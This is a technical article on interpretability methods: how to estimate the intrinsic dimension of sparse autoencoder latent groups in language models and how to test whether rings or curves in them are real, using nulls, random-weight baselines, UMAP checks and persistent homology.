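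**Boundaries** usually lower the estimate. For example, a point 1 unit from the end of a line segment has neighbours along 2 units of line within a distance of 1, but only along 3 units within a distance of 2, so the counting formula gives 0.58 instead of 1. Few points on a long curve are this close to an end, but in many dimensions most points are near a boundary. The outer tenth of the radius contains 88% of the volume of a 20-dimensional ball, compared with 19% of the area of a flat disc. Using TwoNN, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux obtained 4.64 for a solid five-dimensional ball and 4.90 for the five-dimensional sphere, which has no boundary.

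**Curvature** affects the estimate only when it is large relative to the distance between neighbours. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux changed the radius of a sphere from 0.01 to 100, the estimates stayed the same because every distance grew in proportion. Dimension is harder to estimate for shapes that bend in many directions. From 500 points on a three-dimensional manifold that bends through six dimensions, the Levina–Bickel estimator gave 3.36 and local PCA gave 5.83. Local PCA can count each direction of bending as an extra dimension, while the Levina–Bickel estimator uses distances to near neighbours, which bending changes only slightly.

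Uneven density affects TwoNN less than most methods, because TwoNN assumes constant density only as far as each point's second neighbour. Extreme unevenness can still distort the estimate. Facco and colleagues drew 2,500 points in 20 dimensions from a distribution with a dense centre and very distant outliers. The line fit estimated the dimension as 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. In Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's tests, uneven sampling increased the errors most for high-dimensional spheres and balls.

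Noise causes the largest errors. In their survey, Binnie and colleagues placed 2,500 points on a six-dimensional sphere of radius 1 in an 11-dimensional space and added random noise in every direction. TwoNN's estimate rose from 5.85 to 8.58 at the lowest noise level and to 10.23 at the next. They describe the lowest level, 0.01, as a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. A variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1, is more plausible because nearest neighbours on this sphere are about a third of a unit apart, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would hardly move them.

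Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse, because adding points brings the nearest neighbours closer together until the distances between them are mostly noise. The effect of noise therefore depends on its size relative to the neighbourhood. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), which compares ten estimators on 24 manifolds, sets its noise levels relative to neighbourhood size.

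Placing the same sphere in a space of 50 dimensions instead of 6 did not change the estimates, because the distances between points stay the same. A group of seven latents therefore gives the same estimate whether a researcher uses activation vectors with thousands of entries or seven coordinates within the group's span.

Estimators disagree much more on real data than on artificial shapes. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared several on the face images that Tenenbaum and colleagues used to test Isomap, in which only three variables change. TwoNN gave 3.49, the Levina–Bickel estimator 4.34, local PCA 10.05, and CA-PCA, a version of local PCA that corrects for curvature, 25.71. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux nevertheless recommend TwoNN and CA-PCA as the default choices, adding DANCo, which also uses the angles between neighbours, if the two disagree. The evidence for CA-PCA comes from artificial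 shapes, and its result on the faces is a good reason not to rely on it when a manifold bends through many dimensions. Binnie and colleagues found no estimator or setting that worked well everywhere, and they advise running several estimators over a range of settings.

### Estimates for whole layers of language models

Interpretability researchers know these tools mainly from studies of whole layers, which treat the activation vectors from many texts as a single cloud. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open-weight models and applied the Levina–Bickel estimator, TwoNN and Gride to the vectors at the last token of each question. The estimated dimension of the feed-forward outputs rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell. In most models, the peak was near the layer where a confident answer first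 emerged.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) studied six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found intrinsic dimensions of only 1% to 3% of the number of entries in an activation vector. For GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, that would be about 8 to 23 dimensions. Mabrok describes the profile across layers as an hourglass rather than a hump, so its shape may depend on the models, the texts or where in the layer the vectors are taken. The absolute values are also uncertain, because distance-based methods tend to underestimate dimensions in this range. An estimate for a whole layer combines every topic and style in the texts, so it is weak evidence about the dimension of any one concept.

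## Why do dimension estimates go wrong on latent groups?

A latent group is meant to represent a single concept, so its dimension should be easier to interpret than a whole layer's. But the standard estimators assume that the points are sampled at random from a smooth manifold, and group reconstructions can break this assumption in several ways.

Few dimension estimates exist for latent groups, and no published study seems to have applied TwoNN or a similar estimator to the reconstructions for days, years or colours. Most published figures, such as Mabrok's 15 to 22 dimensions, describe whole activation vectors. Levinson came closest to an estimate for groups by fitting simplexes (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues) to groups of latents. The method describes each point as a mixture of the corners and stops adding corners when the fit no longer improves much. On a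 small transformer trained on artificial data, it found the right dimension for all five known components. But it assumes that the shape is a simplex, so it would count a ring as two-dimensional rather than one-dimensional, because a ring fits inside a triangle.

### The number of active latents sets a ceiling

An SAE's output consists of flat pieces, one for each region of activation space in which the same latents fire. Budd and colleagues show that each piece can fill only as many dimensions as there are active latents. The same holds for a group. If m of its latents fire, the reconstruction is a sum of m decoder directions with positive weights, so it lies in a flat cone of at most m dimensions. Scaling every point to length 1 removes one more:

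| Group latents active at once | Most dimensions within a region | Most dimensions after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

Estimators that use only near neighbours mostly compare points where the same latents fire, so the estimate can reflect how many latents fire together rather than the dimension of the concept. Colours need at least two coordinates, hue and lightness, but if an SAE never uses more than two colour latents at a time, the estimate at small scales can't exceed 1 after scaling. Similarly, if no more than two month latents ever fired together, an estimate of 1 for the months would not be evidence that the concept is one-dimensional.

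The estimate can even be correct by coincidence. When an SAE breaks a circle into six short radial segments, an estimator returns about 1, which is the dimension of a circle. But it is measuring position along the segments, which is unrelated to position around the circle.

The estimate can also be too high. In a diluted SAE, five latents may fire at each point of a curve. If the context changes their activations independently, the reconstructions fill five dimensions.

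A different kind of autoencoder could adapt to the dimension of the data. Budd and colleagues show that the most accurate autoencoder made of flat pieces would run PCA separately in each region. It would keep only components whose variance exceeded the penalty for using another dimension, so the number of components would depend on the local intrinsic dimension. But the first component in one region would be unrelated to the first component in another. SAEs share latents between regions, which makes the latents easier to interpret but the reconstruction less accurate.

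Counting active latents is therefore a poor way to measure dimension, as Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, found on artificial data. They trained several autoencoders on points from three flat four-dimensional spaces, then on points from four curved manifolds, and counted the latents in use on each:

| Autoencoder | Three flat spaces (true dimensions 4, 4, 4) | Four curved manifolds (true dimensions 5, 5, 10, 10) |
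|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on total activation | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| TopK SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |

The TopK SAE could use only four latents per point on the flat spaces, but it used different ones in different places, so it needed up to ten in total.

Lu and colleagues' method, VAEase, learns how much noise to add to each latent on each input. Latents that carry information get almost no noise, and the model shrinks the noisiest ones to nearly zero. Lu and colleagues prove that, as the decoder's own noise approaches zero, the best solution uses as many latents on each manifold as the manifold has dimensions.

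This theorem doesn't cover most latent groups. It requires that each manifold can be smoothly deformed into ordinary flat space, which rules out circles and spheres. It also assumes that each data point lies on one of the manifolds, whereas an activation vector is a sum of many concepts. When Lu and colleagues trained VAEase on about two million activation vectors from a Pythia language model, it used 22.5 latents per input on average. That average is for whole activation vectors, so it is not the dimension of any one concept.

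The best way to check whether the number of active latents is capping a group's dimension estimate is to repeat the estimate on the full activation vectors projected onto the span of the group's decoder directions, which don't have that cap. Estimates at scales that cover several flat pieces of the data also help, because together the pieces can follow a curved shape.

### Intensity adds a dimension

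If a concept varies in intensity, its ring becomes the surface of a cone, which has two dimensions. The estimate is 2 at scales smaller than the spread in intensity and may fall to 1 at larger scales. Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2 in one of their toy datasets. This produces a band 1.5 wide, so any estimator that uses near neighbours would return about 2.

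Scaling each point to length 1 removes differences in intensity, but only if it is done before centring. Centring moves the origin away from the tip of the cone, so points that differ only in intensity no longer lie in the same direction from the origin. Scaling after centring therefore leaves a two-dimensional patch. Points should not be scaled for concepts such as formality, where intensity matters.

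### Clumps, even spacing and copies

TwoNN assumes that points are drawn independently, as both *Twins* (2026), a study of image features, and Joshi and colleagues point out. Weekdays, years and repeated text all break this assumption.

Suppose a cloud contains 1,000 tokens for each day of the week, in seven tight clumps. The 999 nearest neighbours of every token are tokens for the same day, so neither TwoNN nor the Levina–Bickel estimator with ten neighbours compares tokens from different days. Both measure the scatter within a day, which comes from intensity, context and noise, so the estimate would be the same if the clumps lay on a line or in no order. If only one latent fires for each day, scaling makes all the points in a clump identical, and TwoNN divides zero by zero.

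More text doesn't help, because it adds points to the same clumps. Using more than 1,000 neighbours brings in other days, but there are only seven positions to compare. So no neighbourhood size gives a meaningful dimension for the weekday ring.

For a concept with more values, such as the year, averaging all the tokens for each year removes the clumps and gives one point per year. But the averages may be too regular. If they are evenly spaced along a curve, each point away from the ends has two nearest neighbours at the same distance. The ratio of the two distances is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so TwoNN's estimate is infinite. For the same points, the Levina–Bickel formula gives 1.38 with ten neighbours and 1.20 with 20. Comparing the 8th neighbour with the 16th works better, because the 16th is exactly twice as far away, which gives a dimension of about 1.

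Text that appears twice in the data can lower the dimension estimate. Web text contains many copied notices and date stamps, and two copies of the same sentence produce almost the same activation vector. Suppose the true dimension is 2, so log μ averages 0.5, where μ is the ratio of the second-nearest distance to the nearest. If a tenth of the points have a near-copy 100 times closer than their next neighbour, log μ is 4.6 for those points. This raises the average to 0.91 and lowers the estimate, which is the reciprocal of the average, to 1.1. Leaving out the largest tenth of the ratios, as Facco and colleagues do, would remove most of this error. It would not help with three or more copies, because then both neighbours are copies and the ratio reflects tiny differences between them.

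Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, where they treated the tokens of a single text as a point cloud. Texts whose sentences overlapped more had lower estimated dimensions, and broken, repetitive output from weaker models had extremely low ones. For latent groups, a simple precaution is to remove duplicate passages and take at most one token from each document.

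### Other concepts leak into the group

Bhalla and colleagues warn that many SAE latents have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to more than one concept. Suppose a latent for high temperatures also fires more strongly in recipes than in weather reports. Each temperature then produces a streak of points instead of a single point, and the estimate rises by 1 at scales shorter than the streak. Other independent influences like this can each add a dimension, up to the number of active latents.

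The choice of text can therefore change the estimate. Pedashenko and colleagues estimated a dimension of about 8 for scientific texts and about 10.5 for fiction. These figures are for whole texts, but the difference is a reason for caution when comparing groups of latents that fire on different kinds of writing.

Templates reduce leaks by keeping the context almost constant. Placing every value of the concept in the same set of contexts and averaging over those contexts can also reduce leaks. Either method can remove part of the concept itself. For example, a template filled only with pure, bright colours would make colour look one-dimensional, because lightness would hardly vary.

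### What a small sample can reveal

In 1992 the physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle worked out how large a correlation dimension n points can reveal. There are about n²/2 pairs of points. In d dimensions, the share of pairs closer than a tenth of the cloud's width is roughly 10⁻ᵈ. An estimate needs at least a few such pairs, so

d < 2 log₁₀ n

The limit on the dimension that can be estimated is 4 for 100 points, 6 for 1,000 and 8 for 10,000. The datasets that Bhalla and colleagues built from templates range from 99 ages to about 4,000 geographical coordinates, which is enough to estimate the dimension of a curve or a surface. But even with 99 independent points, TwoNN has a 95% margin of error of about 20%, and ages at equal steps are not independent.

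Estimators that use the k nearest neighbours have no such cut-off and return a number for any sample with enough points. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) published one of the few estimates for sets of SAE latents in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They applied the Levina–Bickel estimator, with ten neighbours, to the decoder directions of latents that respond to a single word and its variants. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the estimate was 60.4 for these latents and 118.4 for the others.

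The layer has only 331 single-word latents, for which the Eckmann–Ruelle limit is about 5. In 60 dimensions, a point's tenth-nearest neighbour is typically only 4% further away than its nearest, so the estimate depends on very small differences in distance. The comparison is also uneven, because the set of other latents is much larger and small samples tend to lower estimates in high dimensions. A fairer test would compare the 331 latents with random sets of 331 others. Cho and colleagues also report an estimate of 31.4 for the last layer, although they count no single-word latents there.

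Even if the figures were reliable, they would measure how the directions for hundreds of unrelated words are spread out, not the dimension of a concept.

TwoNN's estimates can also drift as a sample grows, because the distance scale at which it measures dimension depends on the sample size. In *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a study of droplet shapes, the correlation dimension stayed at 1.9 at every sample size, while TwoNN's estimate rose. Running TwoNN on random subsamples of different sizes reveals such drift.

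### Why a concept with one coordinate can measure as two

The errors described so far come from the SAE or the sample. Another error comes from the concept's own geometry and would remain with unlimited data and no noise. The argument below is a derivation, not an experimental result, and starts from the exponential law that Karkada and colleagues fitted to how months and years occur together in text.

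Let s be the separation of two values, such as two years, and suppose that the cosine similarity of their unit vectors u and v is exp(−|s|/σ). Their squared distance is then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 exp(−|s|/σ) ≈ 2|s|/σ, when |s| is much smaller than σ

Distance therefore grows with the square root of the separation. With σ equal to 20 years, vectors one year apart are at a distance of 0.31 and vectors four years apart at 0.60. On a smooth curve, four times the separation would give nearly four times the distance.

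A point's neighbours within a distance r are the values with |s| < σr²/2. If there are ρ values per unit of s, their number is

N(r) ≈ 2ρ × σr²/2 = ρσr²

The count grows as r², as on a flat sheet, so the estimated dimension is 2.

TwoNN also gives a dimension of 2. For points at random positions along a curve, the probability that the second neighbour is more than m² times as far along the curve as the first is 1/m². Straight-line distance here grows as the square root of distance along the curve, so the ratio μ of the two neighbours' straight-line distances satisfies P(μ > m) = m⁻², which is TwoNN's law for a surface. Local PCA does even worse. Short stretches of the curve have the same geometry as a long random walk, so the variance of component j is proportional to 1/j², and a rule that counts every eigenvalue above 5% of the largest would return 4.

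Each estimator is correct by its own definition of dimension. The ideal curve is so rough at every scale that its fractal dimension is 2, although one coordinate is enough to locate a point on it. By the same reasoning, a concept with two coordinates and exponential similarity would have an estimated dimension of 4.

At larger scales, the estimate rises above 2, because distance levels off as similarity approaches zero. Ignoring the ends of the ordering, the slope of log N(r) against log r is

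2(exp(q) − 1)/q, where q = |s|/σ

The estimated dimension is 2.1 when the neighbourhood reaches a tenth of σ either way, 2.6 at half of σ and 3.4 at σ. If σ were 20 years, a neighbourhood reaching ten years either way would already give 2.6.

The effect disappears at small enough scales because the roughness comes from faster and faster waves, and a real representation contains a limited number of them. If a loop of length L has H harmonics, the curve becomes smooth at separations well below L/(2H), and the estimate returns to 1. For the 366 dates of the year and six harmonics, L/(2H) is about 30 days. A group of 12 latents can't hold more than six harmonics of a loop, because each harmonic needs two dimensions. Small groups may therefore avoid part of the error by leaving out the fastest waves.

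The theory behind the exponential law covers only word embeddings, so whether latent groups show this effect is an open question. Researchers can easily check by using the year labels to average the points for each year, then measuring the distances between averages 1, 2, 4 and 8 years apart. If the squared distance doubles each time the gap doubles, a single coordinate would produce an estimate of 2. If it quadruples, the curve is smooth at that scale and this explanation fails.

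### The spectral gap

Bhalla and colleagues use PCA to check the groups that their Ising procedure finds. For each group, they collect the latents' activations and look for a sharp spectral gap, which is a sudden drop in the ordered list of eigenvalues. If a few large eigenvalues are followed by very small ones, the activations lie close to a low-dimensional flat space.

The number of eigenvalues before the gap is a linear dimension, so a gap is evidence that a group is compact, but it doesn't show how many coordinates the concept has.

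A strongly curved group may have no sharp drop in its eigenvalues. For a loop with exponential similarity and σ equal to half its length, the first pair of eigenvalues is 3.7 times as large as the second pair, the second is 2.2 times as large as the third, and the third is 1.8 times as large as the fourth. If similarity decays ten times faster, the first pair is only 1.27 times as large as the second. A check that requires a sharp drop would reject both loops, although each needs only one coordinate.

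Using activations instead of reconstructions makes the problem worse, because every latent has its own perpendicular axis. If n equally common latents fire one at a time with the same strength, the covariance matrix of their activations has n − 1 equal eigenvalues. This happens whether or not the latents cover a continuous concept.

A group of latents can fail the check even when it reconstructs the data perfectly. When six latents cover a circle and the two nearest each point fire with the right strengths, the reconstructions have exactly two nonzero eigenvalues. The activations have five substantial eigenvalues, which account for 29%, 29%, 16%, 16% and 10% of the variance. Decoding removes the last three because they correspond to combinations of decoder directions that cancel out. Running the check on reconstructions as well as activations would avoid rejecting this circle, but a loop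 with many harmonics would still have no eigenvalue gap.

### A protocol for latent groups

These errors push the estimate in different directions and can cancel out, so a plausible number from a single run is weak evidence. The following steps separate most of them:

1. **Cloud.** Remove duplicate passages and take one token per document. Build two clouds from the same inputs: the group reconstructions, and the activation vectors projected onto the group's decoder span. Subtract the decoder's constant b before projecting, so that both clouds have the same origin. Record how many of the group's latents fire at each point.
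2. **Scaling.** Run the estimate on the original points and again after scaling them to length 1, without centring first. A drop of about 1 suggests that one of the dimensions was intensity. For the scaled reconstructions, compare the result with the number of active latents minus 1. An estimate at that ceiling says nothing about the concept.
3. **Scales.** Use Gride, or another estimator that can skip the closest neighbours, over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes. If the concept has discrete values, average the points for each value and ignore the first few neighbours. Look for a plateau that survives when half the data is removed, and check how distance grows with separation before interpreting an estimate of 2.
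4. **Comparison.** Run the same code on an artificial curve and an artificial surface with the same number of points, spacing and noise. Then run it on random groups of latents with the same number active at once. If the concept's estimate matches the curve's but the random groups give the same number, the SAE's sparsity may be enough to explain it.

An estimate is most credible when both clouds give the same plateau, below any ceiling set by the active latents. The seven weekdays provide too few positions for a plateau to form, so it is better to report their order and the distances between them than a dimension.

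## Which checks on the data separate a real shape from a spurious one?

A ring or curve in a plot of a latent group can come from chance, a search through many groups, the plotting method or the SAE. No single check covers all of these, because each shows up differently in the data.

### Chance and the right comparison

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar exercise for language models, which is to run the whole analysis on systems that lack the claimed structure. If B such null runs each produce a score, the p-value of the real result is

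p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With B null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.25 for three runs, 0.048 for 20 and 0.0099 for 100. A handful of random groups is therefore too few to show that a ring is unusual.

The simplest comparison for a latent group is a null group, a set of latents picked at random. Levinson divided a dictionary at random into sets of the same sizes as the real groups, and three of them passed the screen that had yielded the 13 selected groups. Each random latent should also fire about as often as the one it replaces, because latents that rarely fire give few points. Even with sizes and firing rates matched, random latents seldom fire together. Two latents that each fire independently on one token in a thousand coincide on one in a million. A real group can therefore differ from its null groups merely because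 its latents share a topic. A stricter comparison uses latents for a topic without a natural order, such as dog breeds.

Surrogate data are artificial points that keep some properties of the real ones. The easiest to make is a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. Comparing the real points with this cloud can reveal a hole, but not whether two components explain an unusual share of the variance, because the PCA variances are the same in both. If the real points form a ring of radius 1, none of them lie within 0.5 of the centre, but about 22% of the surrogate points do. For group reconstructions, this comparison is too easy to pass. Researchers drop inputs on which no latent fires, and some SAEs set weak activations to zero, so the cloud of reconstructions can have a hole around the origin whatever the concept. Null groups go through the same encoder and have the same hole.

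Elsayed and Cunningham developed a more flexible method for recordings of many neurons, which form a three-way table of times, neurons and conditions. The method draws random tables that match the recordings' means and covariances on average but are otherwise as unstructured as possible. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* used it to check whether rotating patterns of brain activity were more than a by-product of smooth, correlated signals. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* compared three versions, which kept the covariances over time alone, over time and neurons, or over time, neurons and stimuli.

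Researchers can build a similar table for a latent group by putting every month into every template and recording the coordinates of each reconstruction. The result of the test then depends heavily on which covariances the surrogates preserve. Surrogates that preserve the covariances between months also keep December close to January, so they contain the ring. If the ring is no stronger in the real data than in these surrogates, it is still real, and the similarities between pairs of months explain it.

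A test of whether an ordering closes into a cycle should use surrogates that are smooth but open. One can measure how similarity falls as values get farther apart in the ordering, generate random open curves with the same falloff, and compare the distance between their ends with the distance between the ends of the real data. The random curves also have harmonics and produce arches, so an arch alone won't distinguish the real data from them. If the real data form a true cycle, their ends will be unusually close compared with those of the random curves.

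Shuffling the labels can't replace this test. It destroys the order, so a line of years passes a shuffle test as easily as a ring of months does. A significant result shows that position is related to the label, but not that the curve closes or that component 2 is a separate variable.

| Null | What it keeps | What it removes | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents, matched for number and firing rate | the SAE's sparsity and thresholds | the shared concept | the group has more structure than unrelated latents |
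| Gaussian cloud with the same covariance | the PCA variances | holes, clusters and bends | the cloud has a hole |
| Shuffled labels | the positions of the points | the link between position and label | the positions follow the labels |
| Random open curves with the same fading similarity | smoothness and harmonics | any closure beyond chance | the two ends meet |
| The same network with random weights | the architecture and the text | what the network learned | training produced the shape |

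All these tests are weaker on small groups. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports that rotations that were significant in the full set of neurons were no longer significant when the number of neurons was reduced to match the number of muscle or movement signals. A group of seven latents may likewise fail a test because it provides too little data.

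### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights is a demanding baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment in which simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer gave significantly better results than 100 copies of the model with random weights.

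Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Another language model described each latent and used the description to predict where the latent fired. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the predictions were about as good for the randomised models as for the trained ones. As a control, the team gave every word a fresh random vector each time it appeared, and the predictions fell to near chance.

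Most latents from the random networks responded to only one word or a few, and they didn't become more abstract in later layers as the latents of trained networks did. An SAE trained on a random network may therefore have a latent for "January" and another for "July", so finding such latents is little evidence that a model has learned the calendar. The arrangement of the latents could be better evidence, but Heap and colleagues tested single latents, not the shapes of groups.

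A test that compares shapes in trained and randomised models would depend on which weights the researchers randomise. Heap and colleagues kept the trained word embeddings in one version and randomised them in another. Trained embeddings already contain a ring of months, and random layers may preserve part of it, so the first version tests whether training the later layers adds anything to the ring. In the second version, the months start as unrelated vectors, but nearby seasonal words, such as "ski", could still introduce some order unless every month appears in the same templates.

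### The best of many plots

At a p-value threshold of 0.05, about 50 of every 1,000 groups with no real shape will pass. Dividing the threshold by the number of groups corrects for this, but for 1,000 groups the threshold becomes 0.00005, and a p-value that low requires at least 19,999 null runs. Repeating the entire search on null data and recording only the best score each time takes less compute. If the best real group scores higher than the best group from each of 19 null searches, p is 0.05 for the search as a whole.

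Choosing among several planes to plot also raises the chance of finding a spurious shape. If the seven days of the week had random positions, the chance of finding them in the right order around a ring would be 1 in 360. Trying all six planes, one for each pair of the first four components, raises it to about 1 in 60. For the months, the chance after six tries is still only about 1 in 3 million.

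Few papers describe their selection as openly as *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates from the small language model Qwen3-0.6B and displayed the most interesting ones, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. They call these plots cherry-picked and say that the selection took about an hour. For comparison, they also plotted the first four latents without choosing:

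- One combined two unrelated sets of words, "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other.
- One responded to a comma, to "and", and most strongly to the two together.
- One was a single direction for conditional clauses, strongest on "if".
- One was a single off-centre direction for the phrase "at the".

None of the four is a ring. Dooms and Gauderis estimate that about half of the candidates they inspected had some nonlinear structure, although most concepts looked mainly linear. Their method differs from a standard SAE, so these proportions may not apply to standard SAEs, but the contrast shows that selected plots are weak evidence about a typical group.

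Besides reporting how many groups they examined, researchers can split the text in half, choose the group, plane and settings using one half, and then plot the other half without changing those choices. This removes patterns that depend on particular tokens, but not a shape that the SAE imposes, because the same SAE processes both halves.

### Whether the plotting method made the shape

Running UMAP with ten random seeds is a weaker test than it seems, because by default all ten runs start from essentially the same layout and may agree for that reason alone. A better test also varies the number of neighbours and starts some runs from PCA. A gap that moves between runs is an artefact, but one that stays in place should still be checked in the original space by comparing the distance across it with the usual distance between neighbours. A tangled layout after a random start is not evidence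 against a ring, since UMAP often fails to remove tangles that the start introduced.

Distortion scores measure how well a map keeps neighbours together. Trustworthiness falls when neighbours on the map were not neighbours in the data, and continuity falls when neighbours in the data end up apart on the map. Averages of these scores can miss the most important error. Suppose UMAP cuts a ring of 1,000 points once and otherwise preserves their order. If each point has 14 neighbours, seven on either side, the cut separates only 56 of the 14,000 neighbour pairs, so 99.6% of pairs remain neighbours even though the ring has become a line. Colouring each point by the share of neighbours it has lost would show the cut.

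van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, object that such scores are hard to interpret and can't separate errors in the neighbour graph from errors in the layout. Their alternative uses labels and needs only the graph. The precision of point i is

Pᵢ = (total weight of its links to points with the same label) / (total weight of all its links)

or 1 if the point has no links. Recall is the share of all other points with the same label to which point i is linked. Suppose a Tuesday token has links of weight 1, 0.6 and 0.4 to other Tuesdays and links of 0.3 and 0.2 to Wednesdays. Its precision is 2.0/2.5, or 0.8. If there are 1,000 Tuesdays in total, its recall is only 3/999, or 0.003. Recall is therefore always low when a label has many more points than the graph has links per point.

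A layout can't recover structure that the graph lacks, so comparing the scores for the graph and the map shows where the problem is. If the graph groups the labels well and the map doesn't, the problem is in the layout.

van der Hoorn and colleagues designed the scores for clusters, and for a continuous concept a perfect score is bad news. If every weekday token has a precision of 1, no link joins one day to another, so the graph is in separate pieces and has lost the order of the days. A small change makes precision useful for curves, which is to count links to adjacent values as correct. The Tuesday token then scores 1. For years, one could accept links of up to five years, so that a link from 1910 to 1990 counts as an error. Points with low scores would mark possible short-circuits in Isomap and UMAP alike.

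### Whether another dictionary gives the same shape

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations about equally well with different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near their random starting values. One version fixed the decoder directions, another kept them at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, and a third fixed the encoder directions. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on targeted edits of the model, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Good scores on these measures therefore don't show that the directions in a group are the right ones.

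The random decoders could also serve as a null for plots of decoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues drew some of their random directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as 100,000 real activation vectors. If groups of these directions look as flat or as curved as the real group, the shape may come from the overall spread of the activations. In plots of group reconstructions, however, a random dictionary could still reproduce a ring that exists in the model, so finding the ring with both dictionaries would cast doubt on the learned directions but wouldn't suggest that the ring is spurious.

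The most encouraging result about stability comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who trained SAEs of different designs on Llama 3.1 8B and compared them using optimal transport, a method that finds the closest overall match between two sets of items. The decoder directions matched poorly, and the latents' activations on random text matched only slightly better. When the researchers limited the comparison to inputs from one manifold, such as the years, the activations aligned strongly. They conclude that the SAEs capture the same shape but divide it among their latents differently.

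This supports using groups instead of single latents, but part of the agreement may come from the narrower inputs. If only the year changes from one sentence to the next, two SAEs have fewer ways to differ than they do on random text. An equally narrow set of sentences about an unordered topic would be a useful control.

Researchers can apply the same idea to one group by comparing its shape in two SAEs. For each SAE, they find the month latents, average the group reconstructions for each month, and list the 66 distances between pairs of months. A high correlation between the two lists means that the shapes agree, even if the SAEs divide the ring differently. The comparison can also help explain gaps in a shape. An SAE with six latents for a circle of hues, one active at a time, leaves gaps at the midpoints between them, and a second SAE with seven latents would leave gaps elsewhere. If the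 gaps move while the order of hues stays the same, the SAEs made them, but gaps that stay between the same hues more likely come from the model or the text.

### Finding loops without a picture

Persistent homology finds loops directly from the distances between points, without a plot. The usual version works as follows:

1. Choose a distance τ, starting at zero, and link every pair of points no more than τ apart.
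2. Wherever three points are all linked to each other, fill in the triangle between them.
3. Increase τ. A loop is born when links close a ring that the triangles don't fill, and it dies when they do fill it.
4. Record the difference between the two values of τ, which is the loop's persistence.

Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have no links until τ reaches 0.87, the distance between adjacent points. Seven links then form a ring. At 1.56 each point also links to the points two places away, which creates a band of triangles around the ring but leaves the middle open. At 1.95 every point links to every other and the triangles fill the middle. The ring's persistence is 1.95 − 0.87 = 1.08.

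If seven points are all equally far apart, every link and triangle appears at the same distance threshold and no loop forms. Persistent homology can therefore distinguish weekdays in a ring from weekdays with no arrangement. It ignores labels, though, so a ring in the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday would score as well as one in calendar order.

The scale at which a loop is born indicates how continuous the ring is. On a densely covered circle of radius 1, the loop is born near 0 and dies at about 1.73. If an SAE has broken the circle into six short segments, the loop is born at 0.87, because of the gaps between segments, and dies at 1.50. If the last link that completes the loop joins 1999 to 1900 and is much longer than the others, the points may form an open curve whose ends happen to come close. Here too, the distances should come from the full cloud and not from a flat plot.

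Chance creates small loops in almost any cloud. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, therefore score a single loop by how far it stands out from the next one:

s = (p₁ − p₂)/p₁

where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest persistences. If the weekday loop has a persistence of 1.08 and the next has 0.27, s is 0.75. The score is 0 if no loop dies at a distance at least 1.25 times its birth distance.

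### Why noise hides loops in many dimensions

If noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is added to every coordinate of points on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, the average squared distance between two points increases by 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25. Two points from the same place on the circle are then about 2.5 apart, and two from opposite sides are about 3.2 apart. The data still contain the circle, but these distances are so similar that links between points appear almost everywhere at once. In two dimensions, the same noise would give distances of about 0.5 and 2.1.

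In tests with 1,000 points in 50 dimensions, Damrich and colleagues found that the loop score fell to zero when the noise reached about 0.2. With noise of 0.25, straight-line distances revealed no loop in more than about 30 dimensions. Noise is less of a problem for small latent groups because their reconstructions fill few dimensions, but reconstructions from all 77 month latents that Dalili and Mahdavi identified could fill dozens.

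The remedy relies on the fact that near neighbours remain informative after the distances have become similar. Damrich and colleagues link each point to its nearest neighbours and replace straight-line distances with distances based on random walks through the graph. One option is the diffusion distance, which diffusion maps also use. Another is effective resistance:

R(i, j) = (average steps from i to j + average steps from j to i) / (total number of link ends in the graph)

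If every link were a one-ohm resistor, R would be the resistance between the two points. In large graphs, R depends almost entirely on how many links each point has, so the researchers use a corrected version that subtracts the contribution from these link counts.

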